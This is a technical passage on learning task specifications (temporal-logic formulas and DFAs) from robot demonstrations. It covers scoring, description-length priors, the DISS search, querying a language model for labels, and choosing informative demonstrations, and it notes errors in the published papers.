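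That experiment fitted the success rate p separately for each rule. This weakens the guarantee because even a wrong rule is scored with the success rate that best fits the demonstrations. The effect is small in the non-causal model. For ten demonstrations, the fitted probabilities of all possible recordings sum to about 4.7, whereas fixed probabilities would sum to 1. The analyst can allow for this by requiring another 1.5 nats of evidence.

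The guarantee covers only rules that were candidates before the analyst saw the recordings. To include the list of ten runs, the analyst would have to count all of the roughly 2¹⁷⁸ possible lists as candidates. A description-length prior can handle a class of that size. If the analyst writes each rule in a code where no rule's bits form the beginning of another's, then by Kraft's inequality the sum of 2^(−L) over all the rules is at most 1, where L is a rule's length in bits. The chance that a wrong rule of L bits outscores the true one by 3.0 + 0.69L nats is at most 2^(−L)/20, so the chance that any wrong rule does so is at most 5%. This justifies a penalty of 0.69 nats per bit even if the analyst doesn't believe that simple tasks are more common than complicated ones.

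### What a bit should cost

In 2021, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues ranked machines by an "energy" and searched for machines with low energy. The energy is the size of the machine plus a weight times the surprise of the demonstrations, and they set the weight to 1. Because they measured size in bits and surprise in nats, each extra bit of size adds as much energy as a full nat of surprise. Under a prior that halves with each bit, an extra bit would count for only about 0.69 nats. The energy therefore penalises size 44% more than that prior does, and favours simple rules more strongly.

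Vazquez-Chanlatte's dissertation puts the weight on the size instead and sets it to 1/50, so each bit adds only 0.02 nats to the energy. He uses the weight both to convert bits to nats, which would require 0.69, and to express how large a task he expects, through a geometric distribution of sizes with a mean of 50. One number cannot do both. A geometric distribution over sizes would also have to divide the probability of each size among all the machines of that size, and the number of possible codes doubles with every bit. The energy leaves out this division, so at 0.02 nats per bit long machines can dominate because there are so many of them.

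The dissertation also gives a formula for the size of a DFA. If it takes b bits to number the states and c bits to number the colours, a machine with f accepting states and m transitions that change the state takes

3 + 2b + 2c + (f + 1)b + m(c + 2b) bits.

A task with four states, four colours, one accepting state and seven such transitions takes 57 bits, or 39.5 nats, to describe. Vazquez-Chanlatte puts the true task in his experiment at about 40 nats. The task "anything goes" takes 7 bits. If the true task in the constructed example takes 57 bits, the final scores depend on the length penalty as follows.

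| Price per bit (nats) | "Anything goes" (7 bits) | True task (57 bits) | List of ten runs (200 bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 46.1 | 115.6 |
| 0.02 | −0.1 | 44.9 | 111.6 |
| 0.69 | −4.9 | 6.5 | −23.0 |
| 1 | −7.0 | −10.9 | −84.4 |

With a prior of 0.02 nats per bit, the list of recordings scores highest by almost as much as it does without a prior. At 1 nat per bit, "anything goes" scores highest, although the true task would overtake it with an eleventh demonstration.

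A low penalty per bit of rule length helps when demonstrations are scarce. The 2021 experiments used one or two demonstrations and fixed the rationality at 10. With that setting, a successful run in a deterministic world adds less than 10 nats to a rule's score, however narrow the rule is. Two runs add less than 20 nats, but the true task is 50 bits longer than "anything goes", which subtracts 35 nats at the standard penalty. At 0.02 nats per bit, it subtracts 1 nat. A penalty low enough to learn this task from two runs therefore gives little protection against a rule that lists those runs. In the experiments, the program that proposed machines gave some other protection by listing the smallest ones first.

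Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia had already called good priors "essential to avoid over fitting" and to learn from only one or two demonstrations, but they left the choice of prior to future work. They also warned that a prior can make the search arbitrarily harder, because it can outweigh the structure in the likelihood that helps a program find good candidates.

The number of bits a particular clause adds also depends on the code. Each state's number takes two bits when there are four states and three bits when there are five. In the 57-bit machine, adding a fifth state therefore adds 18 bits before the new state has any transitions of its own. An analyst who wrote the same rules as formulas would avoid this jump and might rank two close candidates differently.

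### When a habit looks like a requirement

People tend to take short routes and to repeat routes they know. Suppose the task is to reach a charger within ten steps, and the operator always arrives within six. If random action reaches a charger within ten steps 5% of the time and within six steps 1% of the time, each demonstration favors the six-step rule over the ten-step rule by ln 5, or 1.6 nats. The earlier example used the same two rates for charging with and without drying off, but there the narrower rule was correct. The non-causal score gives the narrower rule the same advantage in both cases, so it can't distinguish the operator's haste from a real drying requirement.

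The 1/k guarantee does not help, because it is an average over runs by the model's demonstrator, which would arrive within six steps in only a fifth of its successful runs. A real operator who likes short routes may arrive that quickly every time, and then the wrong rule's lead grows with every recording. A narrow rule can stay ahead even if a few recordings violate it.

A description-length prior only delays the choice of an overly specific rule, because the penalty for length applies once while evidence accumulates with every demonstration. At the standard rate, a 30-bit clause adds a penalty of 20.8 nats. If the clause makes the rule five times harder to satisfy by chance, thirteen demonstrations offset that penalty. In the most extreme case, the operator drives the identical route ten times. In the constructed world with four moves and ten steps, a rule that permits only that route takes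 20 bits, so its penalty is 13.9 nats, while the ten runs add 138.6 nats of evidence. The evidence for this rule exceeds its penalty as soon as the route is repeated, whereas a rule that lists ten distinct runs could never gain enough evidence to offset its penalty.

An analyst who expects demonstrators to have a certain habit can sometimes include a reason for it in the environment model. For example, Vazquez-Chanlatte suggests modelling a preference for short routes by assuming that the run may end at any step. In a constructed example, a robot chooses once between a route of four steps and a route of eight, and each step has a 10% chance of ending the run. The short route succeeds 66% of the time and the long one 43%, so a causal agent with rationality 10 takes the short route in about 91% of runs. Ten runs that all take the short route are then unsurprising, and a clause that requires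 this route can gain at most 1.0 nat from them. If both routes always succeeded, the agent would choose each equally often, and the clause could gain up to 6.9 nats.

Vazquez-Chanlatte suggests a similar way to handle demonstrators who keep their distance from obstacles. If the model includes some chance of slipping on each move, it can explain why they stay well clear of lava without a rule about how close the robot may go. These methods depend on guessing the reason for the habit. An operator who always turns left first, for no reason connected with success, would still seem to be following a rule about turning left.

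### Limiting the candidates in advance

A restricted grammar prevents some false clauses because it cannot express them. In the 2018 experiment, each candidate applied "historically" or "once" to a short statement with at most four mentions of a colour. No such formula can list ten runs or set a deadline of six steps. The 930 candidates were equally probable, so each had the same small effective penalty for complexity, 9.9 bits.

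The grammar still permits rules that are too narrow, such as "never touch blue". Any run that satisfies this rule also satisfies the water rule. If the robot had stayed dry in all five demonstrations, "never touch blue" would have scored higher than the true answer. The method's success therefore depended on the robot getting wet in at least one demonstration, which a careful operator might have avoided.

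The published grammar does not allow "once" inside a longer formula, so it cannot produce the water rule in the form the paper prints. It can produce an equivalent:

H((¬brown S blue) ⇒ ¬yellow).

This formula requires the robot to stay off yellow whenever it has touched blue and has not touched brown since. It uses eight symbols, while the printed version uses ten. A prior based on formula length would have to use the shortest version of each rule. Otherwise, the prior probability of a task would depend on how someone wrote it.

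The 2021 search covered an infinite class of machines, so it needed other restrictions. Before passing example runs to the program that builds machines, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues removed the white tiles and merged repeated colours into one. This steers the search away from machines that count steps, which makes it less likely to infer deadlines, whether false or real. They made these changes because one of the searches they used for comparison did not work without them.

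Requirements that the analyst already knows can also limit the candidates. The robot in the 2018 experiment already had the task of charging and avoiding lava, so every candidate combined that task with one formula from the grammar. The learner did not have to rediscover the known part, and it could add at most one false formula. But it was also likely to add a formula when nothing was missing. Even if the known task is complete, adding a formula raises the score if all the demonstrations satisfy it and random actions can violate it while still satisfying the known task. With a uniform prior, the learner then chooses a task with an extra formula over the known task alone.

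In a similar experiment, Vazquez-Chanlatte's dissertation measures the size of each candidate as the number of bits beyond those of the known three-state machine. This subtracts the same number from every candidate, so it doesn't change their ranking. The known requirements make a difference because machines that break them are excluded.

### What labelled runs can rule out

The same experiment gave the learner two short colour sequences that the task had to accept. Accepted examples remove rules that are too narrow, whereas known requirements remove rules that are too broad. The operator can rule out the false six-step deadline by showing one run that arrives in eight steps and labelling it acceptable. Labelling a run unacceptable cannot do this, because the false rule may already reject that run.

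Labels need to be combined with a prior or a restricted class of tasks. In the constructed example with ten recordings, the list can be extended to include an eleventh run that someone labels acceptable. Its random rate then rises by a tenth, and its score falls by only 0.95 nats, from 115.6 to 114.7. A prior of 0.69 nats per bit would lower the score by another 13.9 nats for the extra run, and a grammar that cannot express lists would exclude the list.

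The main algorithm of the 2021 paper also uses labelled runs, but it generates the labels itself. These labels are guesses that guide the search towards machines under which the demonstrations are more probable. They add no information about what the operator wants, so they cannot correct a habit as the operator's labels can.

### How far the published tests cover this error

Vazquez-Chanlatte writes that relying on the likelihood alone "will result in overfitting to the data". He recommends a prior that favours small tasks, and adds that randomness in the environment also reduces overfitting. The experiments give only limited evidence about how often the inferred tasks are too specific in practice.

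The six-run experiment could not reveal a bias towards narrow rules, because no candidate was narrower than the true task. A learner with a strong bias of this kind could have given the same answer. The test with the windblown robot has the same limitation.

The 2018 experiment was a better test because its candidates included rules narrower than the true one, and the method still chose the true rule. However, it covered only one task with five demonstrations, and those demonstrations violated "never touch blue", the most obvious overly specific alternative.

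The 2021 experiments were the hardest test because an infinite class of machines can be too specific in endless ways. The best machines found required the robot to dry off before charging. They differed from the true task mainly in which runs they accepted after the robot had visited one particular tile. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues explain that, within 15 steps, almost nothing the robot could do after reaching that tile would affect whether the run was accepted. Many of the resulting sequences had the same energy. The demonstrations could not distinguish between these machines, so which one the program returned depended on the details of the code and the order of the search.

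## Searching for the best-scoring task

An analyst who can score any single rule must still choose which rules to score. Inverse reinforcement learning usually starts with a set of numerical weights and adjusts them gradually to make the demonstrations more probable. A yes-or-no rule such as "reach a charger" has no such weights and can't be changed by a tiny amount, so the score has no gradient for a program to follow.

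Scoring every rule is slow because each one needs its own random rate or its own policy. Vazquez-Chanlatte reports that his planner took 4 to 10 seconds per DFA. With four states and four colours, there are about 11 billion ways to wire a DFA, although some accept the same sequences. Scoring them all at four seconds each would take more than 1,400 years.

The 2018 paper's method finds the best-scoring rule in a finite class, provided that the implications between rules are known. The 2021 paper's method handles infinite classes, such as the set of all DFAs, but it is not guaranteed to find the best-scoring rule.

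### Why the narrowest of several nested rules wins

Suppose that every trace that satisfies rule φ also satisfies rule ψ, and that the same k of the n demonstrations satisfy each rule. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues proved in 2018 that φ then scores at least as high as ψ under the non-causal model with a fitted success rate.

The proof has two steps. The random rate of φ cannot exceed that of ψ, because ψ contains all the traces of φ and possibly more. Both rules have the same fitted success rate, p = k/n, so their scores differ only through q. The derivative of D(p‖q) with respect to q is

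(q − p)/(q(1 − q)),

which is negative as long as q is below p. A higher random rate therefore means a lower score until q reaches p, where the score is zero. Beyond that point, the condition that p is at least q excludes the rule. (The inequality in the paper's Lemma 2 is reversed and would make the score rise with q. The sentence before the lemma and the proof after it have the right direction.)

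The theorem applies only when the same demonstrations satisfy both rules. If ψ accounts for one more run than φ does, either may win.

The theorem also fails for the causal model. In the earlier example of the robot that lands on a charger by chance, the broader of two nested rules scored higher. A search that relies on the theorem is therefore exact only for the non-causal score.

### Searching a chain of rules

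The theorem is easiest to use when the rules form a chain, in which each rule implies the next. Deadlines form such a chain because a robot that reaches a charger within 12 steps has also reached it within 13. In a constructed example, runs last 100 steps and the candidate rules are the deadlines from 1 to 100. The robot reaches the charger after 12, 17, 17, 23 and 40 steps in five demonstrations.

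Deadlines of 13 to 16 steps cannot score higher than a deadline of 12, because the same single run meets all of them. Only four deadlines remain to compare, one for each nonzero number of successful runs that occurs. Their scores below use invented random rates.

| Deadline (steps) | Runs that meet it | Random rate | Score (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 of 5 | 0.02 | 1.5 |
| 17 | 3 of 5 | 0.05 | 5.7 |
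| 23 | 4 of 5 | 0.09 | 7.2 |
| 40 | 5 of 5 | 0.25 | 6.9 |

The 23-step deadline wins although one run misses it, which is why the program has to keep a candidate for every number of successes.

The program doesn't need to test all 100 deadlines to find these four. The number of runs that satisfy a rule never falls as the rules get broader, so a binary search can locate the first rule that k runs satisfy. For 100 rules, that takes about seven checks. If the chain has m rules, the total time is

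O(n · (T_data · ln m + T_rand)),

where T_data is the time needed to count how many demonstrations satisfy a rule and T_rand is the time needed to compute a random rate. Counting is cheap and random rates are expensive, but the number of random rates depends only on the number of demonstrations. With five demonstrations, even a chain of a million rules needs at most six.

### Searching rules that form a network

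In most candidate classes, many pairs of rules are unrelated. For example, neither "never touch blue" nor "touch brown at least once" implies the other. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues therefore arrange the rules in a graph with arrows from narrower rules to broader ones. The rule that no trace satisfies is at one end, and the rule that every trace satisfies is at the other. The graph can leave out any arrow that follows from two others.

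The program starts from the impossible rule and visits the others breadth-first, which means that it visits all the rules one arrow away, then those two arrows away, and so on. At each rule it does the following:

- It counts the demonstrations that satisfy the rule.
- If a direct predecessor has the same count, it skips the rule.
- Otherwise it computes the random rate and the score, and keeps the rule if it is the best so far.

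Comparing counts is enough because every demonstration that satisfies the predecessor also satisfies the broader rule. If the counts are equal, the same demonstrations satisfy both, and the theorem applies.

For example, "never touch blue" implies the water rule. If the robot got wet in some demonstrations, the water rule has a higher count than "never touch blue", and the program scores it unless another narrower rule has the same count. If the robot stayed dry in all of them, the program skips the water rule without computing its random rate.

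For a graph with V rules and E arrows, the running time is

O(E + T_data · V + T_rand · |B| · n),

where B is the largest set of rules in which no rule implies another. If few rules are related, B is nearly the whole class, and the search saves little. The program can tolerate missing arrows, because a missing arrow only leads it to compute a random rate it could have skipped. A false arrow is more serious, since it can make the program skip the best rule.

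### Finding the water rule among 930 candidates

In the 2018 experiment with five demonstrations, the search computed random rates for 172 of the 930 candidates (about 18%) in about 95 seconds. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues report a reduction of about 5.5-fold compared with brute force. The known task was to charge and avoid lava, and the search added exactly the water rule.

The saving matters little at this scale, because computing all 930 random rates at an average of 0.4 seconds each would have taken just over six minutes. The experiment does show that the search saves work. Since brute force would have given the same answer, the recovery of the water rule is evidence for the score and the choice of candidates rather than for the search.

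The 95 seconds also exclude the time to build the graph, which is an input to the search. To find the arrows, the researchers translated the formulas into Boolean logic and used a satisfiability (SAT) solver. Checking every ordered pair of 930 rules would take about 864,000 tests. The researchers point out that the tests can run in parallel, that known identities of temporal logic would have supplied most of the arrows, and that the same graph works for any grid with the same four colours.

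This method doesn't extend to the class of all DFAs. For any set of demonstrations, the narrowest DFA that accepts them is the one that accepts only their colour sequences, so applying the theorem would just return a list of the demonstrations. A search through DFAs has to weigh the score against the size of the machine, and it needs a way to choose which DFAs to try next.

### Turning demonstrations into labelled examples

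Since demonstrations lack the labels that programs for fitting small DFAs require, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues proposed in 2021 that the learner should guess them. Their method, Demonstration Informed Specification Search (DISS), repeats three steps:

- It fits a small DFA to the current labels.
- It works out how an agent pursuing that DFA would behave, and looks for a run that the agent might well have taken but the demonstrator did not.
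- It guesses that the DFA is wrong about this run, and adds the opposite label to the list.

The aim is to find a DFA with low energy, which combines its size with the surprise of the demonstrations.

If the current candidate is "reach a charger and avoid lava", the robot's detour to a drying tile after slipping into water is surprising. The program therefore labels the direct route "reject", and the next DFA must rule out going straight from water to a charger.

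A person can spot the relevant alternative by looking at the grid, but the program has to calculate where the demonstrator's behaviour is surprising and whether to remove a run from the rule or add one.

### Where other runs leave the demonstrations

The program first merges the demonstrations into a prefix tree, where runs share a path until they differ. Some nodes represent the robot's choices and others represent chance outcomes. Each run that is not in the tree has a pivot, which is the last node it shares with a demonstration.

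The parts of the history tree outside the demonstrations affect the demonstrations' probability only through one number at each pivot, the pivot value W. At a choice node, W is the log-sum-exp of the Q values of the moves that no demonstration took there. At a chance node, it is the average V of the outcomes that did not occur in the demonstrations. The soft Bellman recursion uses these numbers to compute the probability of every recorded move. A run of 15 steps has about 30 pivots, whereas the full tree of histories on the windy grid has 8¹⁵ leaves, or about 35 trillion.

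The surprise changes smoothly with the pivot values, although it jumps from one rule to the next. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues call this smooth function the proxy surprise. To find its gradient, let p(x, k) be the probability that an agent starting at node x follows the tree to node k and leaves it there. A small increase in the pivot value Wₖ raises the value of node x by p(x, k) times that increase. The log probability of a recorded move from node i to node j is the value of j minus the value of i, so the derivative of the proxy surprise is

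∂ĥ/∂Wₖ = Σ (p(i, k) − p(j, k)),

where the sum runs over all the robot's recorded moves.

A positive derivative means that the demonstrations would be less surprising if the alternatives at node k were worth less. The program can lower their value by removing a run from the rule, because adding a run to a rule always raises the value at that run's pivot. It therefore picks a run that leaves at k and satisfies the candidate, and labels it "reject". If the derivative is negative, it picks a run that violates the candidate and labels it "accept". Rejecting a run makes the recorded move better relative to the others, and accepting one makes the recorded move less risky.

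### A worked example of the detour

In a simplified, constructed version of the example, a wet robot can take a direct route to a charger, which always succeeds, or a detour over a drying tile. On the detour, a gust blows it into lava with probability 1/32. The run ends when the robot reaches the charger or the lava. In the recording, the robot takes the detour and reaches the charger.

Under the candidate "reach a charger and avoid lava", with the rationality θ set to 10, the direct route has a value of 10 and the detour 9.69. The agent takes the detour 42% of the time, so the recording has a surprise of 0.86 nats. The tree has two relevant pivots.

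| Pivot | Derivative of the surprise | Suggested new label | Surprise afterwards (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The choice of route | +0.58 | Reject the direct route | Below 0.001 |
| The gust on the detour | −0.02 | Accept being blown into lava | 0.69 |

Either label would make the recording less surprising, but rejecting the direct route would remove nearly all of the surprise, and the pivot for that label has a much larger derivative. In the full grid, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues also found the largest derivative, which was positive, at the point where the robot could have taken the direct route.

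A derivative predicts only the effect of a small change. Rejecting the direct route lowers its value from 10 to 0, which at a constant rate of 0.58 would reduce the surprise by 5.8 nats, far more than the 0.86 available. The proxy also leaves out the size of the DFA, so minimising the proxy fully would lead to overfitting. DISS uses the derivative only to choose which run to relabel.

The formula for this choice contains an error in the 2021 paper. According to the text, pivots with large derivatives are the useful ones, but the printed probability of choosing a pivot is proportional to exp(−|derivative|/β), which favours small derivatives. Vazquez-Chanlatte's dissertation has the formula without the minus sign. At the experiment's setting of β = 1/500, the weights of the two pivots in the example differ by a factor of about e²⁸⁰, so the printed formula would practically always choose the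 gust instead of the direct route, and the corrected formula would do the reverse.

After choosing a pivot, the program samples a run from the candidate's policy, because the runs the agent is likely to take affect the pivot value most. It also checks that some DFA in the class can satisfy both the new label and the old ones.

This procedure can go wrong when the demonstrator's last move has the same effect as one it did not take. The program may treat the unused move as a missed alternative and label it "reject". To prevent this, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues propose that the program start by treating all the moves at a node as equivalent, and separate two of them only when it encounters a rule that gives them different values.

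### Fitting a machine to guessed labels

To fit a DFA with m states, the program merges the labelled colour sequences into a tree and tries to assign one of the m states to each node. If two nodes have the same state, the same colour must lead from both to the same next state, and no state may both accept and reject. A SAT solver checks whether such an assignment exists, and if none does, the program tries a larger m. Finding the smallest DFA is NP-hard, so no fast method is known for the worst case, but solvers usually handle a few dozen short sequences well.

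Many different tasks can fit a few labels. For example, if the program has to accept "yellow" and "blue, brown, yellow" but reject "blue, yellow", the smallest machine that does so has two states, dry and wet, and accepts any run that ends dry. This machine captures the effect of drying off, but it also accepts runs in which the robot walks through lava or never charges. Further rounds have to supply labels that exclude such runs.

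In the 2021 experiments, the program listed the 20 smallest DFAs that agreed with the labels and drew one at random, weighted heavily toward the smaller ones. Any program that fits rules to labelled examples could take its place. Vazquez-Chanlatte mentions existing ones for temporal logic, decision diagrams and short programs.

Because the labels are guesses, the search needs a way to abandon bad ones. It uses simulated annealing, which always accepts a change that lowers the energy and sometimes accepts one that raises it. It accepts a rise of d with probability e^(−d/T), where the temperature T falls during the search. In the experiments, T fell from about 100 to 1 over 100 rounds, which reduced the chance of accepting a rise of 20 from 82% to almost zero.

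The temperature was still 86 after 15 rounds, so the search accepted most of its early proposals, good or bad. Every ten rounds, the program kept the search from drifting too far by returning to the labels of an earlier candidate, favoring candidates with low energy.

The pseudocode in both the paper and the dissertation has two further errors that an implementer would need to correct. The reset line chooses the candidates with the highest energy, and the acceptance test is more likely to accept large increases in energy than small ones. The text describes both steps correctly.

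### Two experiments on one grid

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tested DISS on the windy grid with the full task, using runs of up to 15 steps, a fixed rationality of 10 and the BDD planner. In the "monolithic" experiment, the learner received two complete, unlabelled runs and searched all DFAs over the four colours. In one run, the agent went directly to a charger. In the other, it slipped into water and dried off on the way. In the "incremental" experiment, the learner received only the beginning of the second run and the information that the task included charging and avoiding lava.

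The authors compared DISS with two other searches. One listed DFAs in order of size, considering only those that accept the demonstrations. The other was DISS with the pivot chosen at random, which tests whether the size of the derivative helps.

DISS found lower-energy DFAs sooner than either alternative. It needed fewer than six rounds in the incremental experiment. In the monolithic experiment, the energy of its DFAs dropped sharply after about 15 rounds, when it learned that touching lava leads to permanent failure.

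| Experiment | DISS | Random pivots | Listing by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monolithic | 542 s | 764 s | 617 s |
| Incremental | 353 s | 464 s | 820 s |

These appear to be times for complete runs, so they do not show how soon each search found a good DFA. Planning took most of the time, and DISS often returned to DFAs for which it already had a policy, whereas listing produced a new DFA each time. Comparing seconds would therefore have favoured DISS, so the authors preferred to compare rounds.

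Vazquez-Chanlatte repeated the experiments for his dissertation with different settings and took the median of five runs for each value of β. When β was small, so that the search relied heavily on the derivative, DISS took 10 to 30 rounds in the monolithic experiment. In the incremental experiment it took one or two rounds, while listing by size took 13. Performance tended to worsen as β grew and the choice of pivot became more random. This is the best evidence that the derivative is useful, because the random version was otherwise the same program.

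The best DFAs in both experiments included the drying rule and differed from the true task mainly after a visit to the tile mentioned earlier.

Several added assumptions helped the search. The program removed white tiles and merged repeated colours. In the dissertation, Vazquez-Chanlatte also had it exclude every run that touched a colour found only in rejected sequences. This makes "avoid lava" easy to find, but the program could also forbid a harmless colour that appeared only in runs rejected for other reasons.

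The dissertation's incremental experiment needed only one or two rounds, but the known requirements and the two accepted sequences left little to discover except that "blue, yellow" is unacceptable.

All these results come from one task on one small grid, with the same one or two demonstrations. The authors adapted both alternative searches and did not run any competing method in its published form. They argue that such methods search classes of formulas with their own built-in preferences, so a direct comparison would mix the effect of the search with the effect of the formula class. That reason is fair, but we still don't know how DISS compares with those methods on the tasks they were designed for.

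### Writing a task as several small machines

People often describe a task as a list of requirements, which is clumsy to write as a single DFA. In *Learning Deterministic Finite Automata Decompositions from Examples and Demonstrations*, Lauffer, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2022) represent a task as several DFAs, and a sequence satisfies the task only if all of them accept it. Every DFA must therefore accept each sequence labelled "accept", but at least one must reject each sequence labelled "reject".

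They illustrate the advantage with an agent that must observe one symbol before a second and, independently, a third before a fourth. Two small DFAs can check these requirements separately, whereas a single DFA needs nine states to track every combination.

With several machines, "smallest" no longer has one meaning, because two machines of three states each are neither larger nor smaller than one of two states and one of four. Lauffer and colleagues fix the number of machines in advance and return every combination of sizes in which no machine could be smaller in a solution without another being larger. The program starts with the smallest combinations, uses a SAT solver to check whether any machines of those sizes fit the labels, and adds one state at a time where none do.

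This takes longer than fitting a single DFA. Given ten labelled examples and ten minutes, the program could handle up to 11 machines when each requirement involved two symbols, and up to eight when each involved four. With four machines and two symbols, it could handle up to 60 examples.

Lauffer and colleagues then used the program inside DISS, on the same grid with the same two demonstrations. It returned three DFAs that together captured the task exactly. The earlier single DFA had allowed a sequence that the task forbids. The search needed about as many guessed labels as before, fewer than 60, and took about as long.

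The demonstrations contained no more information than before, so the improvement came from writing rules in a new way that changed which ones count as simple. With the description-length code from the dissertation, a single five-state machine for the full task takes 110 bits. Separate machines for lava, charging and water take 15, 15 and 35 bits. Lauffer and colleagues remove some repetition when they join these machines, which brings the total to about 51 bits. At 0.69 nats per bit, the saving of about 59 bits improves the prior for this task by about 41 nats.

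Such a code helps when the true task is a list of requirements. It would not shorten "reach a charger or a drying tile", because that rule combines its parts with "or".

### Adding answers from a language model

DISS can combine labels guessed from demonstrations with labels from other sources. In L\*LM, the 2024 extension, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues obtained some labels from a language model that was given a description of the task. The program queries the model about whether a particular colour sequence is acceptable, and the model has to end its answer with "yes", "no" or "unsure". The researchers had first tried prompting the model for the whole DFA, but the results had little to do with the task.

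The choice of questions matters because there are infinitely many possible sequences. The program finds two small DFAs that agree with all the labels so far and asks about a sequence that one accepts and the other rejects. A "yes" or "no" eliminates one of them. If the answer is "unsure", the program asks about another sequence. It then fits a DFA to all the labels, and DISS uses the demonstrations to propose the next DFA.

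In the experiment, the learner again had two demonstrations on the windy grid and could ask up to 32 questions per round. The model was Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, and its description of the task contained either all three requirements or only the first two. With more questions, the search generally ended with a lower energy, and many runs found exactly the right DFA. Others found DFAs that could hardly be distinguished from it using the demonstrations.

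Without questions, the method is the same as DISS, and none of those runs reached an energy as low as the true task's before hitting the limit on rounds. DISS found better DFAs than the other two searches in the earlier experiments, but that does not guarantee that it will find a rule as good as the true one.

Letting the model answer "unsure" clearly helped. Without that option, the model often wrote in its reasoning that it was unsure but then gave a definite answer, which added false requirements to the DFA. The option mattered most when the authors replaced their method of choosing questions with L\*, Dana Angluin's classic 1987 algorithm. L\* asks about many sequences that have little bearing on the choice between small DFAs, which gives the model more chances to make a damaging mistake. It also can't handle "unsure", so the authors had to count that answer as "no". L\* never did better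 than their own method and often did worse.

Even when the description contained all three requirements, the search needed 5 to 15 rounds of DISS to find a good DFA. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues conclude that the demonstrations remained necessary, but this may be due more to the model, Mixtral, than to the limits of language as a source of information. In the exchange they publish, the model typically checks one of the three requirements and then answers. Mixtral dates from 2023, and a more capable model might answer nearly all such questions correctly. Demonstrations would still be useful for requirements that the description leaves out.

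Answers to questions can also replace demonstrations altogether. In part of his dissertation, *Learning to Solve Long-Horizon Tasks with Formal Logic and Structured Feedback* (2026), Ameesh Shah, a co-author of the 2021 paper, learns DFAs and other rules by asking whether a sequence is acceptable and which of two sequences is preferable. On seven standard test languages, adding the preference questions changed the number of yes-or-no questions little for the simpler DFAs but more for the complicated ones. The method needed more questions when some answers were wrong.

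## Choosing demonstrations and testing the inferred task

A search cannot find a requirement that did not affect the demonstrator's behaviour. Vazquez-Chanlatte gives the example of a task that includes avoiding a colour, demonstrated in a workspace with no tiles of that colour.

Suppose the task is "reach a charger and never touch lava", and the grid has no lava. Every trace that can occur on this grid satisfies either both this rule and "reach a charger" or neither. The two rules therefore have the same random rate q, number of satisfying runs k and success rate p, so they get the same score. They also tie under the causal model, because its recursion starts from the same final values and so produces the same policy. More runs on this grid would not break the tie.

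Only the prior can separate the two rules. In the description-length code for several small machines, a lava clause takes 15 bits, a penalty of 10.4 nats at 0.69 nats per bit, so the learner drops the clause. The 2018 search has a uniform prior and would keep the clause because it checks narrower rules first. Neither result is evidence of what the demonstrator thinks of lava.

Near-ties are more common than exact ties. In a constructed example, random action satisfies rule A 5% of the time, and rule B adds a clause that holds in 99% of the runs that satisfy A. The demonstrator succeeds 90% of the time. If A is the real task, the non-causal score favours it by an average of 0.037 nats per run, so a lead of 3 nats takes about 80 runs. If B is the real task, the same lead takes about 340 runs, because the only evidence for B is the absence of runs that satisfy A but violate the added clause,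 and those would be rare even if A were the real task.

### Setting up informative runs

Demonstrations can distinguish two tasks only where the tasks call for different moves, so the layout and starting position can matter more than the number of demonstrations.

In the worked example of the search, with θ = 10, a wet robot that only has to charge and avoid lava takes the detour over the drying tile 42% of the time, while one that must also dry off takes it almost every time. If the two tasks are equally probable beforehand, one recorded detour raises the probability of the drying task to 70%, and three raise it to 93%. A run in which the robot stays dry leaves the probability at about 50%. If the robot gets wet only when a gust blows it into the water, and it passes the water once per run, the analyst will see a detour in about one run out of 32.

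Starting the robot in the water gives useful evidence every time, and it does not bias the comparison between tasks because the likelihood takes the starting state as given. Keeping only the recorded runs in which the robot got wet can bias the comparison, because the robot's chance of getting wet depends on how close to the water it walks, which can differ between tasks.

Some requirements are too dangerous or too rare to demonstrate. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2020), in *Elaborating on Learned Demonstrations with Temporal Logic Specifications*, point out that most methods assume the demonstrations are enough to learn the task. This assumption often fails when the task has safety requirements that the demonstrations did not contain, so they let the expert add such requirements in temporal logic. If the demonstrations include no lava, for example, writing "never touch red" is simpler than building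 a lava field.

### Showing a task instead of doing it

A teacher can also choose which runs to show. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026; first appeared in 2016) distinguishes doing a task from showing someone how to do it. It uses the concept "even number" to explain what makes an example helpful. The examples 2, 2, 2 and 2, 18, 202 are equally probable as random draws, but a learner who sees 2, 2, 2 will probably conclude that the concept is "the number 2".

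In their model, the teacher imagines a learner who watches the run and applies Bayes' rule. The teacher then chooses a run with probability proportional to

(the learner's probability for the true task after seeing the run)^α.

With α = 0 the teacher chooses at random, and as α grows the teacher settles on the most instructive run. Vazquez-Chanlatte's dissertation adapts this model to yes-or-no tasks, with α = 1. Let E(φ) be the energy of a task, here the surprise of the demonstrations under φ plus the negative log of its prior. The teacher then looks for demonstrations that minimise

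ln Σ exp(E(φ) − E(φ′)),

where φ is the true task and the sum runs over all candidates φ′, including φ itself. With a single rival of equal energy the expression is ln 2, or 0.69. If the rival's energy is 5 nats higher, it falls to 0.007. Good teaching runs are thus unsurprising under the true task and surprising under its rivals.

There are infinitely many DFAs to sum over, so Vazquez-Chanlatte builds up a short list of the rivals that matter, using DISS as the simulated learner:

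1. Draw two runs from the policy for the true task.
2. Give them to DISS and add the two most probable tasks it finds to the list.
3. Search for two new runs that separate the true task from everything on the list.
4. Return to step 2 with the new runs.

Step 3 uses simulated annealing. The program picks one of the runs, cuts it at a random point and replaces the rest with another successful ending from the true task's policy. Cutting at the beginning also changes the starting tile. In the experiments, the program ran at most three rounds, and stopped early if DISS inferred the right DFA or 15 minutes had passed.

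The objective rewards a difference in energy, so it can select a run that is improbable under the true task as long as the run is even more improbable under the rivals. For example, the robot might pace up and down a corridor of water to emphasise a boundary that it never crosses, and a human viewer could miss that it is meant to reach a charger. One remedy is to give the true task's energy extra weight. Vazquez-Chanlatte relies instead on keeping "anything goes" and "nothing is allowed" among the probable rivals, since aimless runs do not separate the true task from those.

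A different problem is that some rivals are nearly equivalent to the true task. If a one-way door forces the robot over two chargers, "reach a charger" and "reach a charger twice" lead to the same behaviour, so no run can distinguish them. When the list contains many such rivals, they dominate the sum, and improving the runs barely changes it. The dissertation suggests merging tasks whose policies differ by less than a small threshold.

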